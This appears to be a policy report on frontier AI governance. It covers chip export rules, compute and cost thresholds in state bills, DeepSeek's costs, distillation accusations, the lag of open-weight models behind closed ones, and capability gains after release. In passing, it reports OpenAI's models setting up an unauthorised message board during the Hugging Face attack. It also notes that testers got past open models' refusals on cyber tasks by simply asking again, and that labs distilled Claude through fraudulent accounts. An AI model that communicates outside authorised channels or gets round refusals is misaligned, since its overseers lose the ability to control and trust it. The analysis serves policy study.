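In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) favours greater transparency and wants governments to monitor inference compute, data and new methods. Ord also wants companies to disclose what their best internal models can do. Disclosure would not stop dangerous use, but it would cover models that a company does not release, which duties on cloud services would not. Disclosure and tests with large amounts of inference compute would together address more of the problem than another way of counting operations.

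### Chip export rules and the H20

American limits on chip exports to China, which began in October 2022, also reflected the importance of training. Caputo says they were meant to keep the chips needed for massive training runs away from rival states. The first rules restricted chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, a combination that large training runs need because thousands of chips must constantly share results. Nvidia responded by making chips for China with slower connections. In October 2023 the government dropped the connection test and relied on arithmetic speed, including speed relative to the size of the chip.

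Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply. It performs only a fraction as many operations per second as the H100, Nvidia's leading chip when the rule came out, but it has more memory and reads from it faster. That combination is often better for inference, because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory to write each token. If the weights take up 80 billion bytes and the chip reads 4 trillion bytes a second, it can write at most 50 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic. When the chip serves many users at once, it can use each read of the weights for all of them, so arithmetic speed matters more. But long reasoning also fills memory with the text so far, which the chip has to keep rereading.

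The rules therefore restricted the H20's weakest feature but not its strongest. Since reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, the chip was also useful for part of the training that the US government wanted to slow. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20 and other chips that matched its memory speed or connections. It started granting those licences that summer.

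## Training cost as a barrier, and distillation

Limits on chip exports slow a rival only if a capable model takes a lot of chips to build. State legislators in California and New York relied on a related premise when they wrote dollar thresholds into their bills, that the cost of a training run limits who can build a capable model. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported spending to train V3, the model on which it built R1, covered less than many people supposed in January 2025, when they thought it had disproved this premise. Distillation is a bigger problem for the premise, because a company that trains on an expensive model's outputs can gain some of that model's abilities without the expense of developing them.

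### Prices in the state bills

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set thresholds in both dollars and computing operations. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, has the text as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation counts. The dollar figures would have risen each year with consumer prices.

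Because a model had to meet both conditions, the price of computing affected which models the bill covered. At the optimistic chip price that Heim and Koessler used, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, so a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. At half that price, the figure would have been 2.9 × 10^26. The annual adjustment for consumer prices would usually have raised the cost threshold while computing got cheaper, widening the gap between 10^26 and the point where the bill applied. Cheaper computing doesn't make a model safer, although the widening gap does suit a test meant to spare small companies.

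New York's RAISE Act started with the same pair of conditions for a newly trained model (New York State Assembly, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). It first defined "compute cost" as the cost of the compute used in training a model, and set the maximum fine as a percentage of the total that the developer reported, so reporting lower costs would have lowered the maximum. The version that passed (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) set fines in fixed amounts but narrowed compute cost to the final training run, so a developer could leave out all earlier experiments and failed attempts.

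### Four kinds of cost

The final training run produces the model that a company releases, and its cost can be small even when the company's total spending is very large. Before that run, researchers use compute to test designs and train small versions, and they abandon the ones that don't work. The company also pays for staff and data, and for serving users after release.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated development costs for several leading models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, spreading the price of the hardware over its working life. Hardware made up roughly half to two-thirds of the cost, research staff 29 to 49 per cent, and energy 2 to 6 per cent. A test based on cloud prices would therefore have left out much of these models' cost.

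The final training runs of released models can also be a small part of a company's compute bill. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to serving users. Most of the $5 billion paid for experiments and other research rather than final runs. These figures cover one company for one year, and outsiders estimated how the money was divided.

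Companies can also shift spending between data and compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point out that human-written data is expensive but uses no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but uses a lot. A developer near a dollar limit could use more machine-generated data, and one near a compute limit could hire more writers.

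### DeepSeek's figures for V3 and R1

DeepSeek published the V3 figure in its technical report of December 2024. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. This covered pre-training, post-training and a stage in between for handling longer texts. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also left out salaries, the purchase of the chips and the cost of serving users.

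According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, many people described DeepSeek's release as a Sputnik moment for the United States. Commentators often compared the $5.6 million with everything an American company spent on AI. A fairer comparison is with the cost of other final training runs, which Anderljung and colleagues had put at tens of millions of dollars for the most advanced models of 2023. V3 was still much cheaper, but by a factor of perhaps ten, not hundreds.

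DeepSeek got a strong model from a modest number of operations, as one would expect when algorithms are becoming more efficient. Its compute was not unusually cheap. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which would cost about $2.3 million at Heim and Koessler's chip price.

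In a version of its R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of R1 at $294,000. That covered turning V3's base model into a reasoning model, mostly by reinforcement learning, but not training the base model itself. Reports that gave $294,000 as the price of building R1 therefore left out most of the direct compute cost. Adding the reported cost of training V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million, which still excludes research, staff and hardware purchases.

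Casper and colleagues call the $5.6 million figure for V3 misleadingly low for another reason. It excludes the cost of training a version of R1 that DeepSeek used as a teacher for V3. They conclude that V3's real cost was much greater. But if the teacher cost about as much to train as the published R1, including it would add only about 5 per cent. The increase could be larger, since DeepSeek has not reported that earlier version's cost, but experiments and abandoned designs probably account for more of the spending left out.

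The NSA, CISA and FBI make a different objection in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of the data that DeepSeek extracted from American models. But their list of models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after both. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3 and R1, although they do not explain the dates. GPT-5 cannot have reduced the cost of the original V3, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list, are old enough to have done so.

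Alongside the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek said that V3's pre-training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. It denied deliberately adding such answers during the final part of pre-training. That would make some learning from OpenAI's models accidental, but outsiders cannot check the claim without the training data.

### From matching probabilities to copying answers

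Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described knowledge distillation in 2015 as a way to compress a large model into a small one. A model that sorts images first gives every possible label a score, z, and then turns the scores into probabilities. For label i, the probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the large model, or teacher, gives a photograph scores of 5 for dog, 2 for wolf and 0 for car. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are about 95, 5 and 1 per cent. At a temperature of 4 they are about 57, 27 and 16 per cent, which makes it much clearer that the teacher finds the animal more like a wolf than a car. The small model, or student, learns to match these probabilities as well as the correct label.

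A larger network's probabilities give the student network more information per example than the label alone. In a test on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after learning from a larger network's probabilities. The larger network itself made 67.

A competitor usually cannot train a student model on a closed language model's full set of probabilities, because the company that runs the model does not reveal them. In the Interconnects essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains that developers instead send the teacher many questions, save its written answers, and train the student to predict that text one token at a time. Both methods are now called distillation, although the newer one is closer to making synthetic data.

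Reasoning traces, the teacher's written steps towards an answer, make especially useful training text because the student can learn the procedure as well as the result. Companies often hide the traces for that reason. A developer can also use the teacher to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, without copying any of the teacher's answers.

### Two experiments

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, showed that inexpensive training can greatly improve a model's performance. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost less than $20 at $2 per chip-hour. The model's score rose from 27 to 50 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition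 and from 49 to 57 per cent on GPQA Diamond.

The mathematics test had only 30 questions, so the gain was seven more correct answers. The $20 also leaves out most of what made the result possible. Alibaba had already paid to train the 32-billion-parameter model, Google had paid to train the teacher, and the researchers had collected about 59,000 questions before choosing 1,000. They showed that a capable model can learn to reason at greater length from very little data, but not that anyone could build such a model from scratch for $20.

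Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) had reported a more discouraging result in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 300,000 to 150 million tokens of text, much of it ChatGPT's answers. Paid raters judged about 70 per cent of the imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and problem-solving, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT unless their training data closely matched the test. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style more readily than its knowledge. Using a stronger base model helped more than adding imitation data.

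Differences in the student models and their training data can explain much of the difference in results. The 2025 students started from stronger models and trained on examples of detailed reasoning, while the 2023 students were smaller and trained mostly on ordinary answers. Distillation appears to work best when the student already has most of the knowledge and needs to learn how to use it. Somebody still has to pay for the pre-training, but when a company publishes its model's weights, others can start from them for free.

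### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was engaged in "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said the three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, often through resellers, because it does not sell Claude in China.

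Anthropic based the attributions on internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and in some cases information from other companies. It said DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind completed answers and used it to grade responses against a list of criteria. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

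The numbers were much larger by September. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reported that Anthropic now attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gave totals of 23 million for Moonshot over the same months and 12.1 million for DeepSeek over 14 days in July. Anthropic also accused both companies of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers. Some of that traffic may have served customers without becoming training data, so a count of exchanges is a poor measure of distillation.

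Two days before Anthropic's September report, the US agencies named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. That is a much stronger claim than saying the companies used Claude's outputs. In February, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the gains from distillation "meaningful" and "substantial", but Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reported that Anthropic could not measure them precisely.

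Lambert tried to estimate how useful the February exchanges were for training. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on a new model. If each of the other two companies' exchanges contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, they would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve post-training meaningfully. The comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. Even at $50 per million output tokens, Exame's figure for Anthropic's most advanced model, 150 to 400 billion would cost $7.5 million to $20 million. That is far below the $100 million in the state bills, and the US agencies say the companies saved money by sharing subscriptions.

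Lambert notes that answers from a stronger teacher can make a student worse, and that after collecting them a developer must still run reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts. In a later essay, *How distillation is used today*, he argues that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning contributes more of a model's final performance. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also describes distillation as a useful start in reasoning, but argues that Chinese progress does not depend on it.

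The US agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, its 2026 model, on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have had any effect. Neither side has published the training records that would settle the question. Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in restricting competitors, while Lambert builds open models and depends on being able to use other models' outputs.

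DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Fox News when it reported the February accusations. China publicly rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to contain Chinese developers, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Critics accused American companies of hypocrisy, since many had trained on other people's writing without permission. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

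The evidence that the accused companies used Claude on a large scale is stronger than the evidence that distillation is their main source of progress. Anthropic can observe requests to its own service, and the US agencies make similar accusations. But neither can train the same Chinese model with and without the disputed data, which would show how much distillation contributed.

Anthropic also argues that people are wrong to take Chinese progress as proof that export controls have failed, because much of that progress depends on American models and distilling at scale requires advanced chips. That may be right, but showing it would require knowing how much the companies gained from distillation. The argument also implies that a country can acquire some capabilities without the chips the original developers used.

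A Senate bill introduced in August aims to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key technical features of closed American models (PolicySoup, *S. 5252 (119th)*, 2026). The National quoted Dario Amodei on 30 November as calling for a "crack down on distillation". Lambert doubts that companies could enforce a complete ban while selling access to their best models, because requests can come through so many accounts and resellers.

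### How New York tried to count distillation

The RAISE Act's sponsors saw that a distilled model could have a frontier model's abilities while costing much less to train, so they added a second way for a model to qualify as a frontier model. In the March 2025 version, a model qualified if a developer made it by applying knowledge distillation to a model that met the 10^26 and $100 million conditions. The version that passed also required the distilled model's final run to cost more than $5 million.

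The duties in New York's RAISE Act applied only to "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Burgher Gray's *New Yorks Raise Act* (2026), a law firm's assessment, overlooked this condition when it warned that the act could catch a startup with $30 million in capital that had spent $5 million on distillation. A company that only distilled models, at $6 million each, would have needed 17 of them to pass the threshold.

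The clause did stop a large company from avoiding the act by releasing small models distilled from its big ones, provided the small models cost more than $5 million. But it would have missed much of the activity alleged in 2026. The definition required the teacher to be larger than the student, but a competitor may not know a closed model's size. It covered only supervised learning, so using Claude as a grader in reinforcement learning would probably not have counted. The teacher also had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations, so if McCandlish is right that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less, the clause would not have covered distilling from those models.

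Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a replacement on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no distillation clause and no test of compute cost. A frontier model must now be trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the developer applies to an existing model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the large-developer test now uses the same revenue limit as California's. A small distilled model can therefore fall outside the law even if its developer has billions in revenue.

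### Counting everything a project spends

Casper and colleagues propose a broader count that covers all the compute and technical costs of a project, including teacher models the developer trained, data it generated and versions it discarded. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had recommended leaving out discarded versions. Casper and colleagues think this would let developers hide substantial work, because a company might train ten models and keep the best one, and counting only that model would leave out nine-tenths of the work. They accept that general research shared among projects is hard to assign to one model.

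They would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that developers have no reason to skip it. They would also exempt free, openly available models and data, partly because nobody can reliably trace what those cost to make. To stop developers from releasing a component openly just to avoid counting its cost, a regulator could still count any component the same developer had released within about the previous six months.

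Their method would have added the teacher's training to DeepSeek's figure for V3, because DeepSeek trained both models. It counts less when another developer trained the teacher. A company that distilled Claude would count what it spent on the requests, or an estimate of the compute they used, but not what Anthropic spent on training Claude. A company that distilled another developer's free open-weight model would not count any of that model's training. Including another developer's training costs would be impractical, since the student's developer usually doesn't know them, but leaving them out means that a project can count as cheap and still produce a capable model.

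Casper and colleagues also want separate limits for cost and compute, so that exceeding either would trigger a duty. SB 1047 covered only models that exceeded both, so a developer could avoid it by keeping either figure low. Under the proposal, developers would submit itemised accounts, with reasons for each estimate and exemption, and officials would review the limits as often as every three to six months.

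A federal bill, H.R. 9925, would apply dollar thresholds to companies rather than individual training runs. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a large developer would be one that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over the previous three years. It would also need to have a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials would review the financial thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them, even if distillation let smaller companies build more capable models.

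## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The cost of a frontier training run limits a capability to a few developers only until somebody publishes an open-weight model that has it. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates from 2026 put the lag between three and seven months, well short of the one to two years that Anderljung and colleagues mentioned for reproducing new results. The estimates differ on whether the lag is still shrinking.

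### Forecasts from 2023 and 2024

In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer, who argued that Google had "no moat" against open models and neither did OpenAI. He thought open models were closing the quality gap within weeks, at a tiny fraction of the cost. His evidence included a chart of the scores GPT-4 gave several chatbots. Vicuna, a small open model trained on shared ChatGPT conversations, got 92 per cent of ChatGPT's score, and Google's Bard got 93 per cent.

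This was weak evidence, because Gudibande and colleagues found that such models mostly imitated ChatGPT's style. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) later compared models of the period on four tests, with scores scaled so that the best model got 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, scored 75.7. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the strongest open model of mid-2023, scored 39.9.

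In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) expected that developers would soon build models for which the risks of publishing the weights could outweigh the benefits. They advised against open-sourcing such models, "at least not initially". Withholding weights protects people only until someone else publishes an equivalent model, so their advice depends on open models lagging behind closed ones. If the Google engineer was right, that protection would last a few weeks.

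The US government did not commit to either forecast. In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, asked the public whether anyone could estimate the time between the release of a closed model and an open one of similar performance. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published that July, NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, but collect and evaluate evidence on the risks and be ready to act. This advice has not gone out of date because it did not assume a particular lag, but following it requires someone to keep measuring the lag.

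### Measuring the lag

Researchers measure the lag by plotting capability scores against release dates and drawing one line through the best closed models and another through the best open-weight models. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in time, and the vertical distance is the gap in capability. If closed models lead by 5 points on an index where scores rise 15 points a year, the lag is 5/15 of a year, or 4 months. If scores rose 30 points a year, the same 5-point gap would be a lag of 2 months. Faster progress can therefore shorten the lag even if the capability gap stays the same.

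The best score rises in steps, because it changes only when somebody releases a better model. Open models therefore fall a day further behind for every day without a better open release, and the lag drops suddenly when one arrives. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so on a strict comparison Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

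Epoch AI's main estimates use a more lenient test, which treats an open model as having caught up unless the closed model's lead is statistically significant. For its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated both models' scores each time. It counted the open model as level if that model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. An open model that is probably worse can pass this test, which shortens the measured lag.

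### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. TIME reported Epoch AI's finding that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released that July, had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Epoch AI later said its earlier estimate of the lag was 5 to 22 months for open models of any size.

In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and the average gap at 7 ECI points. The lag was about nine months shorter than in the 2024 study, but the two studies covered much of the same period, so open models had not gained that much in a year. The newer study averaged the lag over many levels of capability. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4 on the ECI, which is close to the 2024 finding. But closed models improved slowly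 after GPT-4, so open models matched the next few levels much faster. Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

Epoch AI published another estimate in May 2026, covering 1 January to 28 May. Open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11 points. The lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

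A lag of six months fits the 8-point gap better than four months does. The best closed scores in Epoch AI's data rose from about 142 in February 2025 to 159.4 in April 2026, or roughly 15 points a year. At that rate, a gain of 8 points takes about six and a half months. Policy writers who quote the four-month figure are counting statistical ties as catching up.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the lag in cyber abilities only. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

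The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gave the simulations less weight because it had few of them and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going.

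### Different lags for the same model

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) compared scores on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and matched GLM-5.2 with a newer model, GPT-5.4. Z.ai made a stronger claim about its model's coding ability.

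| Measurement of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim, coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | At most 2 months |
| yaroslavvb, general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, work as an agent | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
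| AISI, simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two governments' agreement on short cyber tasks is reassuring, because they used different tests. The other differences have several causes.

One is test contamination. If a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in a model's training data, or a developer can train on very similar tasks. The model then scores better than it would on unfamiliar work. CAISI's programming results suggest this matters. On SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, they scored 42 and 78. DeepSeek's open V4 Pro also fell, from 74 per cent on the public benchmark to 44 on the private one.

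PortBench might also be better at separating strong models, since it requires them to rewrite a whole program in another language. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on it than Opus 4.6, an older model than the two Z.ai compared it with. Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do worse on private benchmarks, and warns that its own estimate may therefore understate the gap.

Easy tests can also hide a gap. GLM-5.2 scored 95 per cent or more on all three school mathematics competitions in CAISI's set, so no model could score much higher. An index that includes many such tests can make models look closer than they are on harder work.

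The measured lag also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Cloutier and colleagues treat Opus 4.5 as the start of the period of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. Kimi K2.6, an open model, passed Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. But GPT-5.2 had scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and no open model beat GPT-5.2 for six months.

None of these measurements covers unreleased closed models. Epoch AI includes only models with enough public results, and leading companies sometimes keep their best models private. Companies may also release a model long after they finish training it. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training ended to release GPT-4. An open model four months behind such a release would be about eleven months behind the end of training.

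### Whether the gap is still shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the time open models take to catch up halves with each new period of AI development. By their count, open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5. They describe a cycle in which a leading company finds a new method and jumps ahead, and competitors then work out what it did, partly through distillation.

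The halving depends on measuring from the first important closed model of each period, and there are only three periods. Their data also allow another comparison, in which the lag has hardly changed in two years. In the earliest period, DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o about seven months after OpenAI released it. In the latest, GLM-5.2 took six months to beat GPT-5.2.

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, by the AI software company Doubleword, found less change than its title suggests. Across 18 measures from Artificial Analysis, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag on coding fell from 15 months to one or two, but it grew moderately on most other measures. People who mainly use models to write software could reasonably believe that open models are catching up everywhere.

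The newest estimates of the lag are longer than the ones that made the claim popular. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, includes an October 2026 finding that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months on cyber tasks. The open model in that comparison was GLM-5.3, the successor to the one AISI tested. In September, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

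The claim that the gap keeps shrinking may therefore be out of date. These results do not prove that the gap is growing, because Epoch AI and AISI use different cyber tests, and the increase in Epoch AI's estimate from three months to four is within the uncertainty of the first estimate. But the narrowing that AISI found came before any open model had matched the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. AISI said its result did not predict whether open models would match that jump.

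### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, an export rule that took the ability of open models into account. It mainly limited how many advanced chips different countries could buy, but it also controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world, with exceptions for businesses from close allies.

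The rule did not restrict open weights, since anyone could already download them. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. This threshold resembles the lower bound that Goodman and colleagues had proposed for supercomputer controls, but it would have risen automatically as open-weight models improved, exempting more closed models.

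Someone would still have had to decide which model was more powerful. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^26 operations to train GPT-4.5, about twice the threshold. In Epoch's October 2025 data, GPT-4.5 scored 136.42 on the ECI. Five weeks before GPT-4.5 came out, DeepSeek had released an open model, made by training Meta's Llama on R1's outputs, that scored 136.37. If officials had used that index, a lead of 0.05 points would have kept GPT-4.5 subject to controls.

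Grok 4 shows how much the standard of proof could matter. It scored 147.4 after its release in July 2025, and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 the following January, so a strict comparison of scores could have kept Grok 4's weights under control for more than six months. If officials had accepted a statistical tie, an Alibaba model that scored 145.8 might have ended the controls within three weeks. If they had compared training compute instead, neither model would have ended them. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, while even Llama 3.1 405B, a very large training run for an open model, used only an estimated 3.8 × 10^25.

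Officials never had to make these decisions, because in May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department objected that the rule burdened American companies and treated many friendly countries as second-tier partners. Neither objection concerned the exemption for closed models that open ones had overtaken.

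### A short lag and policy

A short lag can be an argument against controlling closed models. If an open model with the same ability will appear within months, a licence or a delayed release costs the developer money and gives the public little extra safety. Governments would do better to work on defence, such as fixing software and training hospital staff to handle attacks. The Diffusion Rule's exemption partly followed this reasoning.

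The lag can also be an argument for acting sooner. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so a government that wants to test or prepare for a dangerous ability has to start when it first appears in a closed model. AISI takes roughly this view, describing the lag as preparation time for defenders who can already use the best closed models.

How much people can prepare in a few months depends on the danger. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A browser maker can respond by shipping fixes faster, but a hospital with old equipment may need years to replace it.

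Removing safeguards takes attackers little extra time. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers usually only had to ask again. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved building attacks on software. AISI also found the open models cheaper to run. One simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

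Defenders benefit from open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

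The evidence supports assuming that anyone may have a closed model's abilities within about half a year, and using tests of cyber ability, rather than a general capability index, to plan for cyberattacks. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models for cyber risk covers certain closed models but reportedly not open ones (The Next Web). Such a review could keep a dangerous ability out of general use only until an open model acquired it.

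## Treating a released model as a fixed product

A review before release is useful only if the model people later use has roughly the abilities the reviewers measured. Product regulation works on this premise. A laboratory can test one kettle, and the result applies to every kettle of that design until the manufacturer changes it. But people can add abilities to a language model the day after release, without changing its weights, by writing better instructions or connecting it to other software.

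### Changes after release

The prompts, tools and scaffold are the cheapest things to change. A scaffold can, for example, have the model write a program, test it, read the error message and try again. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a chemistry system that linked copies of GPT-4 to laboratory equipment. Given a one-line request to synthesise ibuprofen, the system could search the web, work out a procedure and write code for the laboratory robot.

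Some of these systems do things that no model had done before. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, give the example of Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. Big Sleep was the first agent of this kind to find a zero-day, a security flaw that the software's maker does not know about. Outside developers have since built similar systems. But Goemans and colleagues write that most products built on frontier models do not meaningfully advance what AI can do. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit if regulators shifted some duties to the companies that use its models.

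Other changes are harder for testers to anticipate. A customer can fine-tune the weights or pay for more inference than the testers used. A government can combine a model with classified data that the developer has never seen. Many copies can work together, and a test of a single copy would not show what the group can do. OpenAI's models worked together in July 2026, when they set up an unauthorised message board during the Hugging Face attack.

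Developers also update their own models after release, often without saying much about it. *Silent Updates* (2026) cites the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies' openness and found that disclosure after release was one of their weakest areas.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A calculator that improves arithmetic and a prompt that improves reading comprehension are hard to compare because their test scores are in different units. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. If an enhanced model trained with compute C gets a score that an unenhanced model would need compute C′ to reach, the gain is C′ / C.

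One example is Toolformer, a model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Training the original model took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. With the tools, it scored higher than GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train (about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP). Tool use therefore improved the model's results on those tests more than a roughly 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning added only about 0.1 per cent to the training compute.

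Davidson and colleagues analysed fourteen enhancements, including these six.

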